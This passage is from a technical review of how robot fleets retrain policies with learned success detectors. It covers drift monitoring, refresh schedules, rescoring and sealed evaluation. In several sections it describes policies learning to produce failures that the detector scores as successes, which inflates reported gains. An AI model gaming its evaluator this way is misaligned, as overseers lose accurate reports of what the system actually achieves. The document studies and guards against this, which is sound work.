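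**Unfamiliar-input scores** measure how far new data differs from the training data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests for such differences can raise an alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen. Retraining the policy changes what the detector sees, so a sensitive test may go off every round. A failure that closely resembles the successes in the training data may not trigger the test at all.

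Some monitors use the policy's internal activations to predict failure before it becomes visible. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), engineers must refit these monitors for each policy. Because a practice loop changes the policy every round, the team needs new outcome labels every round.

**Shifts in the distribution of scores** are hard to interpret, because average scores rise both when the policy improves and when the detector mistakes more failures for successes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) got more stable error estimates by using the proportions of true labels in the training data as a reference. That is a poor reference for a robot fleet, because retraining is supposed to change the proportions of successes and failures.

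These signals are still useful for choosing extra episodes to label. The team should keep those episodes separate from its random sample, since including episodes chosen for looking suspicious would distort the estimated error rates.

### Early warnings in the basket and driving loops

Huang and colleagues tested whether data from one round could predict a false gain in the next. In the basket loop, they tried to predict the 13 of 72 rounds in which the gap between the reported and sealed gains reached ten points. Their 48 signals included statistics of the policy's movements and the judges' error rates.

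Each signal's AUC here is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen round that preceded a large gap above one that preceded a small gap. Random guessing gives 0.5. Twenty of the 48 signals reached 0.6. The best signal was the arm's total commanded vertical motion, with an AUC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.91).

When researchers test many signals, some will look good by chance. With 13 large gaps and 59 small ones, the AUC of a useless signal has a standard error of about 0.09. If the signals and rounds were independent, about 6 of 48 useless signals would reach 0.6, and the best would typically score around 0.7. The vertical-motion result is well above 0.7, but its stated interval doesn't account for picking the best of 48 signals. The rounds also weren't independent, because they came from only 18 runs.

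A signal can also pick up differences between tasks instead of drift. The number of times the gripper opened or closed had an AUC of 0.68 overall but 0.31 within tasks, where the relationship was reversed. Vertical motion was still predictive within tasks, with an AUC of 0.80. Vertical motion may be worth logging on similar robots, but all three tasks involved putting an object in a basket, and the study didn't test the signal on a new task.

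In the driving loop, only 2 of 13 signals reached 0.6, and the best reached 0.67. With 17 large gaps in 36 rounds, the best of 13 useless signals would score about that well by chance. The best signal also required labels, since it was the frozen critic's rank correlation with the true driving scores.

Past gains were no better at predicting the next gain. Huang and colleagues used each policy's previous two rounds to predict a range for its sealed gain, and the true value fell within that range in 48 of 114 basket rounds. A range fixed before the run contained the true value in 74 of them.

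### Did the system change, or the judge?

A monitored score can change because the system changed or because the judge that scores it did. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses two monitoring processes to separate these causes in language-model products, where the judge is another language model that its provider may update without notice.

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Li records the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs.
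2. The main process tracks the quality of new answers. A cheap model scores all of them, and the main judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap model's errors.
3. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. The anchor process checks whether its gap to the human scores has moved.
4. If only the main process raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor process raises one first, or within a set waiting period after the main alarm, the verdict is "judge".

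A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so a lasting shift in their gap must come from the judge.

Both processes collect evidence like a gambler who bets that something has changed. For the anchors, the gambler starts with one unit of money, and after $n$ anchor scores has

$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[1+\lambda_i\,(g_0-g_i)\big].$$

Here $g_i$ is the latest gap between judge and human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ is its original average. The bet size $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results. This bet makes money if the judge has become harsher, and a second bet with the sign reversed makes money if the judge has become more lenient.

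If the judge hasn't changed, each bet is fair, so the gambler's money doesn't grow on average. The probability that one unit ever grows to $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ there is at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units. The team can therefore check after every score and stop at any time without exceeding the false-alarm limit. Li ran ten such bets, two for each of five scoring criteria, and raised the threshold to 100 to keep the overall limit at 10%.

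An ordinary significance test repeated after every observation has no such protection. In Li's experiments on chatbot answers, a rolling test at the 5% level raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor process.

Li also tested real changes to the judge. The anchor process detected a switch to a newer, more lenient model in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on text summaries. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify as the cause, because the lower scores made the product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries.

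These results came from a setup with 200 anchors, where one was rescored at every fifth item. In a test with an artificial change to the judge, Li used 50 anchors and rescored one at every twentieth item. With that setup, the main process usually raised its alarm too early, and the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

### Adapting the method to a robot fleet

Li's method would miss the most worrying case if a team applied it to a fleet unchanged. Suppose the detector is frozen and a new policy produces more failures that look like successes. The anchor scores don't change, and the reported success rate goes up. Li's main process raises an alarm only when scores fall, so the verdict would be "none".

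The main process would instead have to compare the detector's verdicts with outside labels on fresh episodes. The anchors would still help find the cause.

| Errors on fresh episodes | Errors on anchors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No drift detected |
| More | Same | The new policy's episodes are harder to judge, or the cameras or surroundings have changed |
| More | More | A refresh has changed the detector, and the policy may have changed too |
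| Same | More | A refresh has damaged the detector on cases the current policy rarely produces |

The process should track wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes separately, because the two errors can cancel out in an average. It should also track each task or site separately where there are enough labels. In Li's tests, one process for all topics never detected a mild drop confined to one topic, while separate processes did. New kinds of failure need an "other" category until the team has seen enough of them to name them.

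Other monitoring methods already track errors on new data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests whether errors have risen by a harmful amount, ignores harmless changes and allows labels to arrive late. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many automatic ones. For a fleet's success rate, the basic idea is

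$$\hat s = \text{reported rate on all episodes} + \text{average of (true label} - \text{verdict) on labelled episodes}.$$

Suppose the detector reports 95% success on 1,000 episodes. On 100 other episodes, it accepts 94, but a person finds that only 86 succeeded. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 95% gives an estimated success rate of 87%. If the detector's only errors on those 100 were the 8 failures it accepted, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 7 from the 100 human labels alone. The improvement is modest because the detector makes many mistakes, and a more accurate detector would reduce the margin further.

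The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the change. If accepted failures rise from 1% to 2% of all episodes, even a gambler who knew both rates in advance would need about 600 labelled episodes, on average, to multiply a stake by ten. For a rise from 2% to 10%, about 30 would be enough. In the basket loop's look-alike round, accepted failures made up 22% of the evaluation episodes, so a team could probably have found the problem with a few dozen random labels before the next round of training.

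## How often should the detector be refreshed, and on what data?

No published study appears to have varied how often engineers refresh a robot's success detector while keeping everything else the same. A sensible default is to check the detector on fresh labels every round and retrain it only when it fails the check. The retraining data should include both the current policy's mistakes and the trusted labels from earlier rounds.

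### Three schedules

The table compares three schedules, assuming that the team refreshes the detector before it trains the policy on the verdicts.

| Schedule | Labels | Delay in correcting a new error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | A new training set each round | None, if the new labels include the error | Each retraining can do damage, and scores keep changing |
| Every $k$ rounds | The fewest | Up to $k-1$ rounds | Fewer changes, but possibly larger ones |
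| When a check fails | A random sample each round, plus a training set after a failed check | None, if the check catches the error | Scores change only when there is evidence of a problem |

Suppose a check takes 300 labels and a refresh takes 700, of which 400 train the detector and 300 test the result. Over 12 rounds, refreshing every round costs 8,400 labels and refreshing every third round costs 2,800. Checking every round and refreshing twice costs 5,000. In general, if a check costs $C$ labels, a refresh costs $L$ and a share $q$ of the checks fail, checking first is cheaper than refreshing every round when

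$$C + qL < L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

With these numbers, checking first saves labels as long as fewer than 57% of the checks fail.

Refreshing at a fixed interval takes the least work because nobody checks the detector between refreshes. This is risky because a single round of filtering can make look-alikes far more common, as in the far-corner example. Checks have a drawback too, because when one fails, people have to produce 700 labels at short notice and the next policy has to wait.

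### What other fields suggest about the interval

The closest experiments come from language models, and their results are mixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a scheme that collects comparisons between answers for a set period, retrains the reward model and the policy on all the comparisons so far, and repeats. It reports that shorter periods bring larger gains, until the amount of computation becomes a burden. Because both models change in every period, the result doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the reward model.

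*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that longer intervals between reward model updates gave better final results when a small model learned to write summaries. This is probably because the value function was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each update, so a policy given a new reward model every 10,000 samples would have learned mostly from poor predictions. Shorter intervals did better early on, so they may suit a team that can train only briefly. A fleet that uses its detector only to filter episodes has no value function and avoids this problem.

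Frequent updates don't always cause instability. *Cooper* (2025) updated its reward model continuously while a language model trained against it, and the reward model's accuracy held steady. In image generation, *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) tried regenerating the reference images behind its reward every 5, 10 or 20 training steps, and 10 worked best. We can't convert these intervals into a number of robot rounds.

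*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) offers an analogy, though it studied a world model rather than a success detector. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. *WoVR* trained policies inside such a simulator and updated the simulator once, using episodes from the improved policy. It compared this with simulators trained only on the starting policy's episodes.

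| Episodes used to train the simulator | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Adding 1,000 new episodes gained almost seven points, while adding another 1,000 old ones gained less than two. Before the update, the policy's success in the learned simulator kept rising while its success in the actual test environment lagged behind. A success detector may also benefit more from new episodes than from old ones, but it does a different job from the simulator. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether a second or third update would have helped.

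### What a refresh set needs

A refresh set needs the current policy's failures, especially those that look like successes, because the old training data lacks them. It also needs successes that the detector rejects. In HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developers train the classifier on an initial 1,200 images and can then add examples that it wrongly accepts or rejects. Those first images come from only about ten attempts, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number, and a team should count labelled episodes as well as images.

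In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) put more effort into near misses. They built on HIL-SERL to train a robot arm on four insertion tasks, including fitting a memory module into a computer. For each task, an operator steered the arm through short attempts and held down a button whenever the task was complete. Images recorded with the button down counted as successes (about 1,500), and all others counted as failures (about 3,000).

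The operator deliberately included partly inserted parts, parts that sat unevenly and modules touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang consider these negatives important for reducing false positives. They then froze the classifier and gave the robot a reward only when its score exceeded 0.85.

This approach suits insertion, where an engineer can list most of the ways a part can sit wrongly. But the operator staged these near misses before the policy started practising. A later policy may fail in ways that nobody staged, so a refresh should use recordings of that policy.

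The refresh data should also include recordings of people helping the robot. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), replacing human labels with a learned classifier lowered the final success rate on one insertion task to 60%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to false positives while a person was helping the robot recover from an error. These moments can look different from both normal successes and normal failures.

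Successes achieved by a new strategy are most likely to be among the episodes the detector rejected, so the team should label a random sample of those episodes. Labeling only the highest-scoring states, as VICE-RAQ does, would miss these successes.

Including old data in retraining lets the detector keep recognising earlier failures. Once a policy has learned to grasp, missed grasps become rare in new recordings, and a detector retrained only on those recordings may stop recognising them. The team might not notice until a worn gripper makes missed grasps common again. The failure-free refresh in the basket loop was an extreme case of this. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also provides some evidence from language models. Its reward model became slightly worse when it was retrained only on comparisons between the newest policy and the previous one.

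Training on many look-alike failures distorts the detector's probabilities, because the training set no longer has the same proportions of successes and failures as the fleet. Suppose the detector can't distinguish a certain look-alike from certain successes. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the detector learns to score them 0.5. If the fleet produces 19 such successes for every look-alike, the correct score is 0.95. The team should therefore set the threshold on a random sample of current episodes and test it on another random sample.

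### Moving the threshold or retraining the weights

Changing the threshold is quick and needs few labels, but it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. It works when the detector still scores successes above failures but accepts too many or too few episodes. It can't separate successes from similar-looking failures that score just as high. For example, the frozen classifier would have needed a threshold above 0.96 to reject the two cans held at the basket's edge, and that threshold would also have rejected every success that scored below it.

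The area under the ROC curve for each kind of failure helps a team choose between changing the threshold and retraining the detector. If the area is still high on fresh labels, a new threshold may be enough. For Robometer's wrong-object failures on the second cabinet layout, the area was below 0.5, so a higher threshold would tend to reject successes faster than those failures. Only retraining or a better view of the scene could help in that case.

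Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) refreshed only the detector's threshold in *ARMADA*, a system that lets several robots work at once and calls a person when one seems to be failing. The detector compares a robot's attempt so far with successful demonstrations and raises an alarm if even the closest match differs by more than the threshold. The comparison uses the policy's own image features, so retraining the policy can change the measured difference even if the detector isn't changed.

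In each round, Yu and colleagues ran 30 episodes to set the threshold, froze it, and ran 30 more to test the detector and collect training data. They based the threshold on a high percentile of the scores from successful episodes and adjusted the percentile after missed failures and false alarms. Average accuracy on four physical tasks was nearly 95%, with failed and successful episodes given equal weight. This shows that a small recalibration each round can work well, but they didn't compare it with keeping the first threshold.

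### Lessons from monitors that predict trouble

Two related systems refresh their monitors every round. Like ARMADA, they check for problems during an episode so that a person can step in, whereas a success detector usually evaluates an episode after it ends.

In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a policy, a failure classifier and a model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. After each round, they retrained all three on the data from every round so far. They labelled the moments just before a person intervened as failures, so the classifier could learn without the robot having to fail.

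Between the second and third rounds, the physical robot's success rate with human help rose from 83.5% to 92.5% at packing coffee pods and from 80.0% to 82.9% at assembling gears. These rates depend on the person and the policy as well as the monitor, so they don't show how much refreshing the monitor helped.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the second system, Sirius-Fleet, in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. It keeps its world model frozen and refreshes two smaller monitors that use the world model's image features. The researchers fine-tune one monitor, a failure classifier, only on human interventions from the latest round. The other monitor detects unfamiliar situations. It clusters features from all rounds and requests help when a new situation is too far from the nearest cluster.

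The distance limit adapts to each task. It is the $\theta$-th percentile of the distances in held-out data, where

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

and $u$ is the share of the work the robot does without human control. The paper's formula has the human share in place of $u$, but its plot and its aim of loosening the limit for stronger policies fit only the robot's share. At $u = 0.2$, the monitor flags about 14% of situations like those in the held-out data. At $u = 0.9$, it flags about 6%.

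Separate thresholds for each task would make sense for a success detector too. Loosening them automatically as the policy improves would be riskier, because most of the remaining failures may look like successes. Sirius-Fleet's rule could also reinforce a mistake: if the monitor misses problems, it triggers human help less often, which lowers the human share and loosens the threshold further.

Intervention labels also need care because they record that a person was worried, and the robot might have recovered unaided. If the episode then ends in success, the team should record that a person helped. Otherwise, they may credit the policy with a success it couldn't have achieved alone.

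Forecasts of success go out of date when the policy changes, which is a reason to favour data from the latest round when training a monitor. Labels for finished episodes stay valid as long as the definition of success doesn't change, so a success detector can train on data from all rounds.

### Rescoring stored episodes

Many teams train each policy on episodes from several rounds. If a team refreshes the detector but applies it only to new episodes, the old detector's mistakes stay in the training data. Suppose the old detector accepted 50 failed episodes that looked like successes, and the new one would reject them. Unless the team rescores the old episodes, every later policy will still learn to imitate those 50 failures.

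In reinforcement learning, mixed labels give the policy contradictory rewards. PAKT stores the reward with each recorded step, which causes no conflict because its classifier is frozen. With a changing classifier, the same look-alike could appear 150 times with the old reward of 1 and 50 times with the new reward of 0. A value network trained on squared error would settle on

$$\underset{q}{\arg\min}\;\big[150(q-1)^2 + 50q^2\big] = 0.75.$$

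This value is lower than a real success's but much higher than a missed grasp's. From a starting position where it can't yet succeed, the policy would still learn to produce the look-alike, even though the current detector gives no reward for it.

A policy can also learn different behavior from old and new data if it can distinguish them. If most of the old labels come from one site and most of the new ones from another, it may stop holding cans at the basket's edge at the second site but not at the first.

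To avoid these problems, the team should freeze the refreshed detector and score all stored episodes with it before training the policy, as FIERCE does. Human labels should override the detector's. The team also has to keep the camera images and the rejected episodes, some of which may turn out to be successes. Recording the detector's version with each verdict makes outdated labels easy to find.

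Rescoring takes computing time but no human work. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-32B, rescoring 100,000 stored episodes would take about 20 hours. A small image classifier would be much faster.

### A worked schedule for 20 robots

In this example with invented numbers, twenty robots put cans into baskets, and each records 150 episodes per round, or 3,000 in total. The next policy will imitate the episodes the detector accepts. Before each round of training, a person labels 300 random episodes without seeing the detector's verdicts. The team has decided in advance to act if failures that the detector accepted make up more than 4% of the sample.

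| Check | New episodes | Labels in the sample | Failures | Failures accepted | False-positive rate | Accepted failures, share of sample | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 90 | 5 | 0.06 | 1.7% | Keep the detector and train the policy |
| Round 2 | 3,000 | 300 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 8% | Buy 400 more labels and retrain the detector |
| Round 2, after the refresh | 0 | 300 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 2% | Rescore 6,000 episodes and train the policy |
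| Round 3 | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 2% | Keep the detector and train the policy |

In round 2, most of the accepted failures are cans held at the basket's edge. The team first considers raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, which would reject 10 of the 24 accepted failures in the sample but also 90 of the 228 accepted successes. The remaining 14 failures would still exceed the 4% limit, so the team decides to retrain the detector.

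The team buys labels for 300 accepted episodes in which the gripper finished near the basket's edge and for 100 random rejected episodes. The accepted episodes include 110 failures, and the rejected ones include 25 successes, mostly cases where the robot tipped a can over the rim. The team retrains the detector on these 400 episodes, the 600 labelled in the two checks so far, and its original training data. It then tests the new version on another 300 random episodes.

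In round 3, the false-positive rate appears to double, from 0.10 to 0.20. With only 30 failures in the sample, this could be chance, and failures that the detector accepts as successes still make up 2% of episodes, so the team leaves the detector unchanged. The team might collect more labels if the robots also used the detector's verdicts to decide when to retry.

The team has collected 1,600 labels for 9,000 episodes, which took about nine hours at 20 seconds each. Refreshing every round would have taken 2,100 labels. Waiting until the third round, with no checks before then, would have taken only 700. However, about 240 failures from round 2 would then have entered the training set as successes, compared with about 60 after the refresh.

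## Who should decide whether the new policy is kept?

The decision to keep a new policy should rest on a sealed evaluation, with test conditions and outside outcome labels that were not used in training. The detector used to select the training episodes can screen out some bad candidates, but passing its check is weak evidence that a new policy is better.

### How one wrong decision carries forward

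If the detector that chose the training episodes also compares the old and new policies, it will probably accept the same kinds of failure again and count them as improvement. Running more evaluation episodes won't correct this, because the error isn't random. In the far-corner example, the true success rate hadn't changed, but the reported gain would stay at about nine points however many episodes the robots ran.

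The policy the team keeps also collects the next round's data. A worse policy supplies fewer successes to learn from, and it becomes the baseline for the next candidate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts and the team wrongly replaces it with one that succeeds in 70%. If the next candidate reaches 75%, even a perfect comparison will show a five-point gain, and the team will keep a policy worse than the one it had two rounds earlier.

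Wrongly rolling back a new policy does less damage at first than wrongly keeping one. It wastes a round of training, but the old policy is still in service and the team can try again. If it happens every round, though, the fleet stops improving.

### A sealed evaluation, step by step

Huang and colleagues took the decision away from the loop's own detector. Each round of their procedure has four steps.

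1. Before training, the researchers fix a pool of test conditions, the success check and the rule for drawing conditions from the pool. Each basket task had a pool of 10,000 conditions, made up of 50 starting positions with 200 random seeds each.
2. They train the new policy with the loop's own detector. The training programs cannot open the sealed evaluation's files.
3. They run the old and new policies from the same hidden condition, score both, and repeat with further conditions until a statistical test reaches a decision or 1,000 pairs have run.
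4. They keep the new policy only if the test accepts it. If the test rejects it or runs out of pairs, the loop rolls back. The training process learns the decision and nothing else.

For each pair, the difference $d_i$ is 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both have the same outcome. The average of $d_i$ over the whole pool is the true gain $\Delta$. From the tenth pair on, the test calculates a range of plausible values for $\Delta$ after every pair. It accepts the new policy once the whole range is above zero and rejects it once the whole range is below zero.

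The range comes from bets like those in Li's method for monitoring a judge, with one gambler betting against each possible value of $\Delta$. A value drops out of the range once its gambler's money has grown 20-fold, and the chance that this ever happens to the true value is at most one in 20. This gives the guarantee

$$\Pr(\text{the test accepts the new policy}) \le \alpha \quad\text{if } \Delta \le 0,$$

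with $\alpha = 0.05$. As with Li's method, the guarantee holds whenever the team stops, but it requires test conditions that are independent of the new policy, which is why they have to stay hidden. If the training process had seen them, it could have fitted the policy to them.

Over $K$ rounds, the expected number of wrong decisions is at most $\alpha K$. In simulations based on the basket tasks, the error rate was below this bound, and the test accepted policies with no real gain at most 1.2% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, it accepted policies with a true gain of three points in 75% to 99% of simulated rounds.

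A test with a 5% limit accepts at most 5% of the candidates that are no better than the current policy, but these can make up more than 5% of the policies the team keeps. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 candidates are real improvements, and the test accepts 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The team keeps 80 better policies and 45 that are no better, so 36% of its acceptances are wrong. That share depends on how common real improvements are, just as a detector's precision depends on how common successes are.

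The average gain measured when the new policy is accepted also tends to be too high, because the test stops when the results look good. A team that wants to know the size of the gain should run a full set of pairs.

### A simpler test with 300 pairs

If the team can fix the number of pairs in advance, it can use the exact McNemar test. Suppose the two policies run from the same 300 conditions with these results.

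| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy succeeds | 198 | 12 |
| Old policy fails | 30 | 60 |

The success rate rises from 70% to 76%. The test ignores the 258 pairs in which both policies had the same outcome and looks at the 42 in which they differed. If the policies were equally good, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

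$$p = 2\sum_{k=30}^{42}\binom{42}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{42} \approx 0.008.$$

The $p$-value is below 0.05, so the team keeps the new policy. If 24 outcomes had improved and 18 had worsened, $p$ would be 0.44 and the team would roll the policy back.

The team should not add pairs after an unclear result and test again, because this produces too many false improvements (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). When Huang and colleagues repeated a fixed-size test after every ten driving recordings, it reported an improvement in 5.9% of comparisons where there was none, against an intended 2.5%. When they ran it only once, on 50 recordings, that rate was 0.8%, and the test found nearly as many real gains as the sequential test with less than half the data.

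Here too, the pairs should cover many starting positions. If the 42 changed outcomes came from seven positions, with six identical results at each, the evidence about new positions would be five improvements and two declines, and $p$ would be 0.45.

No statistical test can correct for mislabelled outcomes. Suppose the example were reversed, so that the new policy is six points worse, with 12 outcomes improved and 30 worsened. If the detector caught all of the old policy's failures but marked half of the new policy's failures as successes, it would count 42 outcomes as improved and 15 as worsened, and report a nine-point gain with $p$ below 0.001.

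### Results on the basket tasks

Huang and colleagues also ran a third version of the basket loop, in which true success on 300 pairs decided whether the new policy was kept. The table covers the first five rounds of each version's nine runs. The sealed test was the reference for all three versions, so the last two columns don't apply to its row.

| Basis for the decision | Policies kept, of 45 | Worse policies kept | Confirmed gains rolled back |
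|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's verdicts on 300 pairs | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| True success on 300 pairs | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Sealed test, up to 1,000 pairs | 12 | n/a | n/a |

The McNemar test, applied to true success, led to the same decision as the sealed test in 44 of 45 rounds. So on these tasks, 300 pairs were enough when the outcomes were correct, and the classifier's labels caused most of the wrong decisions.

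Better decisions didn't lead to clearly better policies. The average gain over the starting policies was 18 points with the sealed test and 21 with the classifier. On new starting positions, the gains were 6 and 2 points. With nine runs each, these differences are too small to show that either version is better. The classifier made few serious mistakes, and later rounds could make up for a lost gain.

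### Why an error-free detector can still keep the wrong policy

The driving experiments are stronger evidence for hidden conditions. In those experiments, the critic kept three worse policies and the sealed test kept none, although the runs produced no real improvements for the test to accept.

In the runs that started from a published driving policy, a perfect judge would have accepted 8 of 15 candidates, although all 15 scored lower in the unseen city. Huang and colleagues found this by applying the test to the true driving scores on the loop's own evaluation frames.

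A better detector can't remove this transfer gap, because the loop's data only covers the loop's conditions. Under other conditions, the new policy could be better or worse than the old one, and the loop's data could look the same in either case. A rule that uses only that data would treat both cases the same way, so it can't be right in both.

Hidden conditions can be useful even when they come from existing sites. About 70% of the drop appeared on unused recordings from the cities where the policy had trained. On those recordings, the same test accepted none of the 60 candidates from all the driving runs. Operators of a robot fleet could likewise reserve some starting positions and objects at their existing sites for evaluation, and also evaluate at new sites if they plan to expand.

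A sealed test can also be too cautious. In the driving loop that improved, the sealed test accepted all 11 of the large first gains but reached no decision on 21 later candidates, most of which had small gains. A test on true scores from the loop's own frames accepted 12 of those 21 and ended with a slightly better policy (0.689 against 0.674). Relying on the loop's own frames was safe there because the gains carried over to the unseen city, but a team can't know beforehand whether they will.

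### Automatic evaluation on physical robots

A simulator can record whether an attempt succeeded, but with a physical robot someone has to judge the outcome and reset the scene each time. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated both jobs at stations where a small robot arm opened and closed a drawer, moved a toy aubergine and folded a cloth.

For each scene, the researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 1,000 images, collected in less than ten minutes while a person steered the robot by hand. They used the resulting classifier once its accuracy exceeded 95%. They mostly reset the scene with a second learned policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations. If resets kept failing, the program messaged a person. One station completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. The researchers estimate that a person would have needed about 16 hours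 to run the same trials.

The automatic evaluation's results had a correlation of 0.942 with those of human-run evaluations of six published policies on five tasks, with 50 trials per policy and task. The classifier was trained on human-steered episodes, so the comparison also tested it on unfamiliar policies. The automatic and human success counts were identical in 18 of the 30 comparisons, and the automatic count was higher in ten and lower in two. Over all 1,500 trials, the automatic evaluation counted 408 successes and the human one 379.

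The largest error was in cloth folding.

| Policy | Automatic count | Human count |
|---|---|---|
| SuSIE | 9 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Open π0 | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

If SuSIE had been the old policy and Open π0 the new one, the automatic evaluation would have shown a gain of six points, while the human evaluation showed a loss of 14. The overall correlation can be high despite such mistakes because the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 98%. Successive policies in a practice loop usually have much closer success rates.

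Some of the differences may be due to chance or failed resets rather than the classifier. In a detailed check of 50 trials, Zhou and colleagues found three in which the reset had failed and the program had wrongly recorded a success.

The classifier was still 96% accurate after two months, which is good evidence that it can stay accurate despite wear and small changes in the scene. But the policies it evaluated had not been trained on its labels, so they had no particular tendency to produce failures that it classifies as successes. Policies may develop that tendency if a fleet uses one classifier for both training and evaluation.

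A sensible compromise is to have the station run and reset the trials and a person judge the recordings. Zhou and colleagues report that checking 50 trials takes one to two minutes. At that speed, a person could judge 300 pairs of attempts, one from each policy, in under half an hour, though failures that look like successes would take longer.

### The cost of human-judged trials

The number of trials depends mainly on the size of the gain. For a paired comparison, a standard approximation is

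$$n \approx \frac{7.9\,\psi}{\Delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain $\Delta$ at the 5% level, and $\psi$ is the share of pairs in which the two policies have different outcomes. The McNemar example has $\psi = 0.14$ and $\Delta = 0.06$, which gives about 300 pairs. Halving the gain would quadruple the number.

In published figures too, smaller differences take more trials to detect. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) puts the number at 600 to 1,500 for a five-point difference, and finds that robotics papers typically run only 10 to 20 trials per condition. In physical experiments by Snyder and colleagues, sequential tests detected a 36-point gap after about 20 trials per policy, but had not resolved gaps of eight and nine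 points after 100.

Sequential testing saves effort when the difference is large. In the basket experiments, the sealed test stopped after a median of 191 pairs, but it used all 1,000 in 32 of 114 rounds. On physical robots, each of those 32 rounds would take 2,000 trials and end in a rollback.

Grading partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports using up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success or failure. A practice loop should use this method with care, since a policy that produces more near misses can earn a higher progress score without completing the task more often.

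Human judges can be biased too, so they shouldn't know which policy they are watching. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the evaluators ran the policies in small groups of trials without knowing which was which. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues ran hundreds of blind comparisons across seven institutions, so blind evaluation can work on a large scale.

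Whether the trials are worth running depends on how often relying on the detector would lead to a bad decision and how much work each failure causes. The 20-robot fleet from the previous section records 3,000 episodes per round, so a policy with a success rate six percentage points lower causes 180 extra failures per round. If each takes a minute to clear up and nobody notices for ten rounds, the total is 30 hours of work. Judging 300 pairs of trials takes a little over three hours at 20 seconds per trial.

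In the basket runs, the classifier kept a worse policy in one round out of 45. At that rate, human-judged trials would save an average of 40 minutes per round, which is less than the time people would spend on them. In the driving runs, the critic kept a worse policy in one round out of ten, and the trials would save about as much time as they took. If each failure took ten minutes to clear up, the trials would be worthwhile in both cases. This estimate leaves out robot time, which would weaken the case for the trials, and the harm to later training data, which would strengthen it.

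The team can run fewer human-judged trials by holding them only when the detector favours the new policy. In the basket runs, this would have required 13 sets of trials instead of 45, with a good chance of catching the one worse policy. It would not have recovered the three lost gains, and it would work badly with a detector like the driving critic, which missed nearly all real improvements. The team should therefore also run trials for some of the candidates that the detector doesn't approve.
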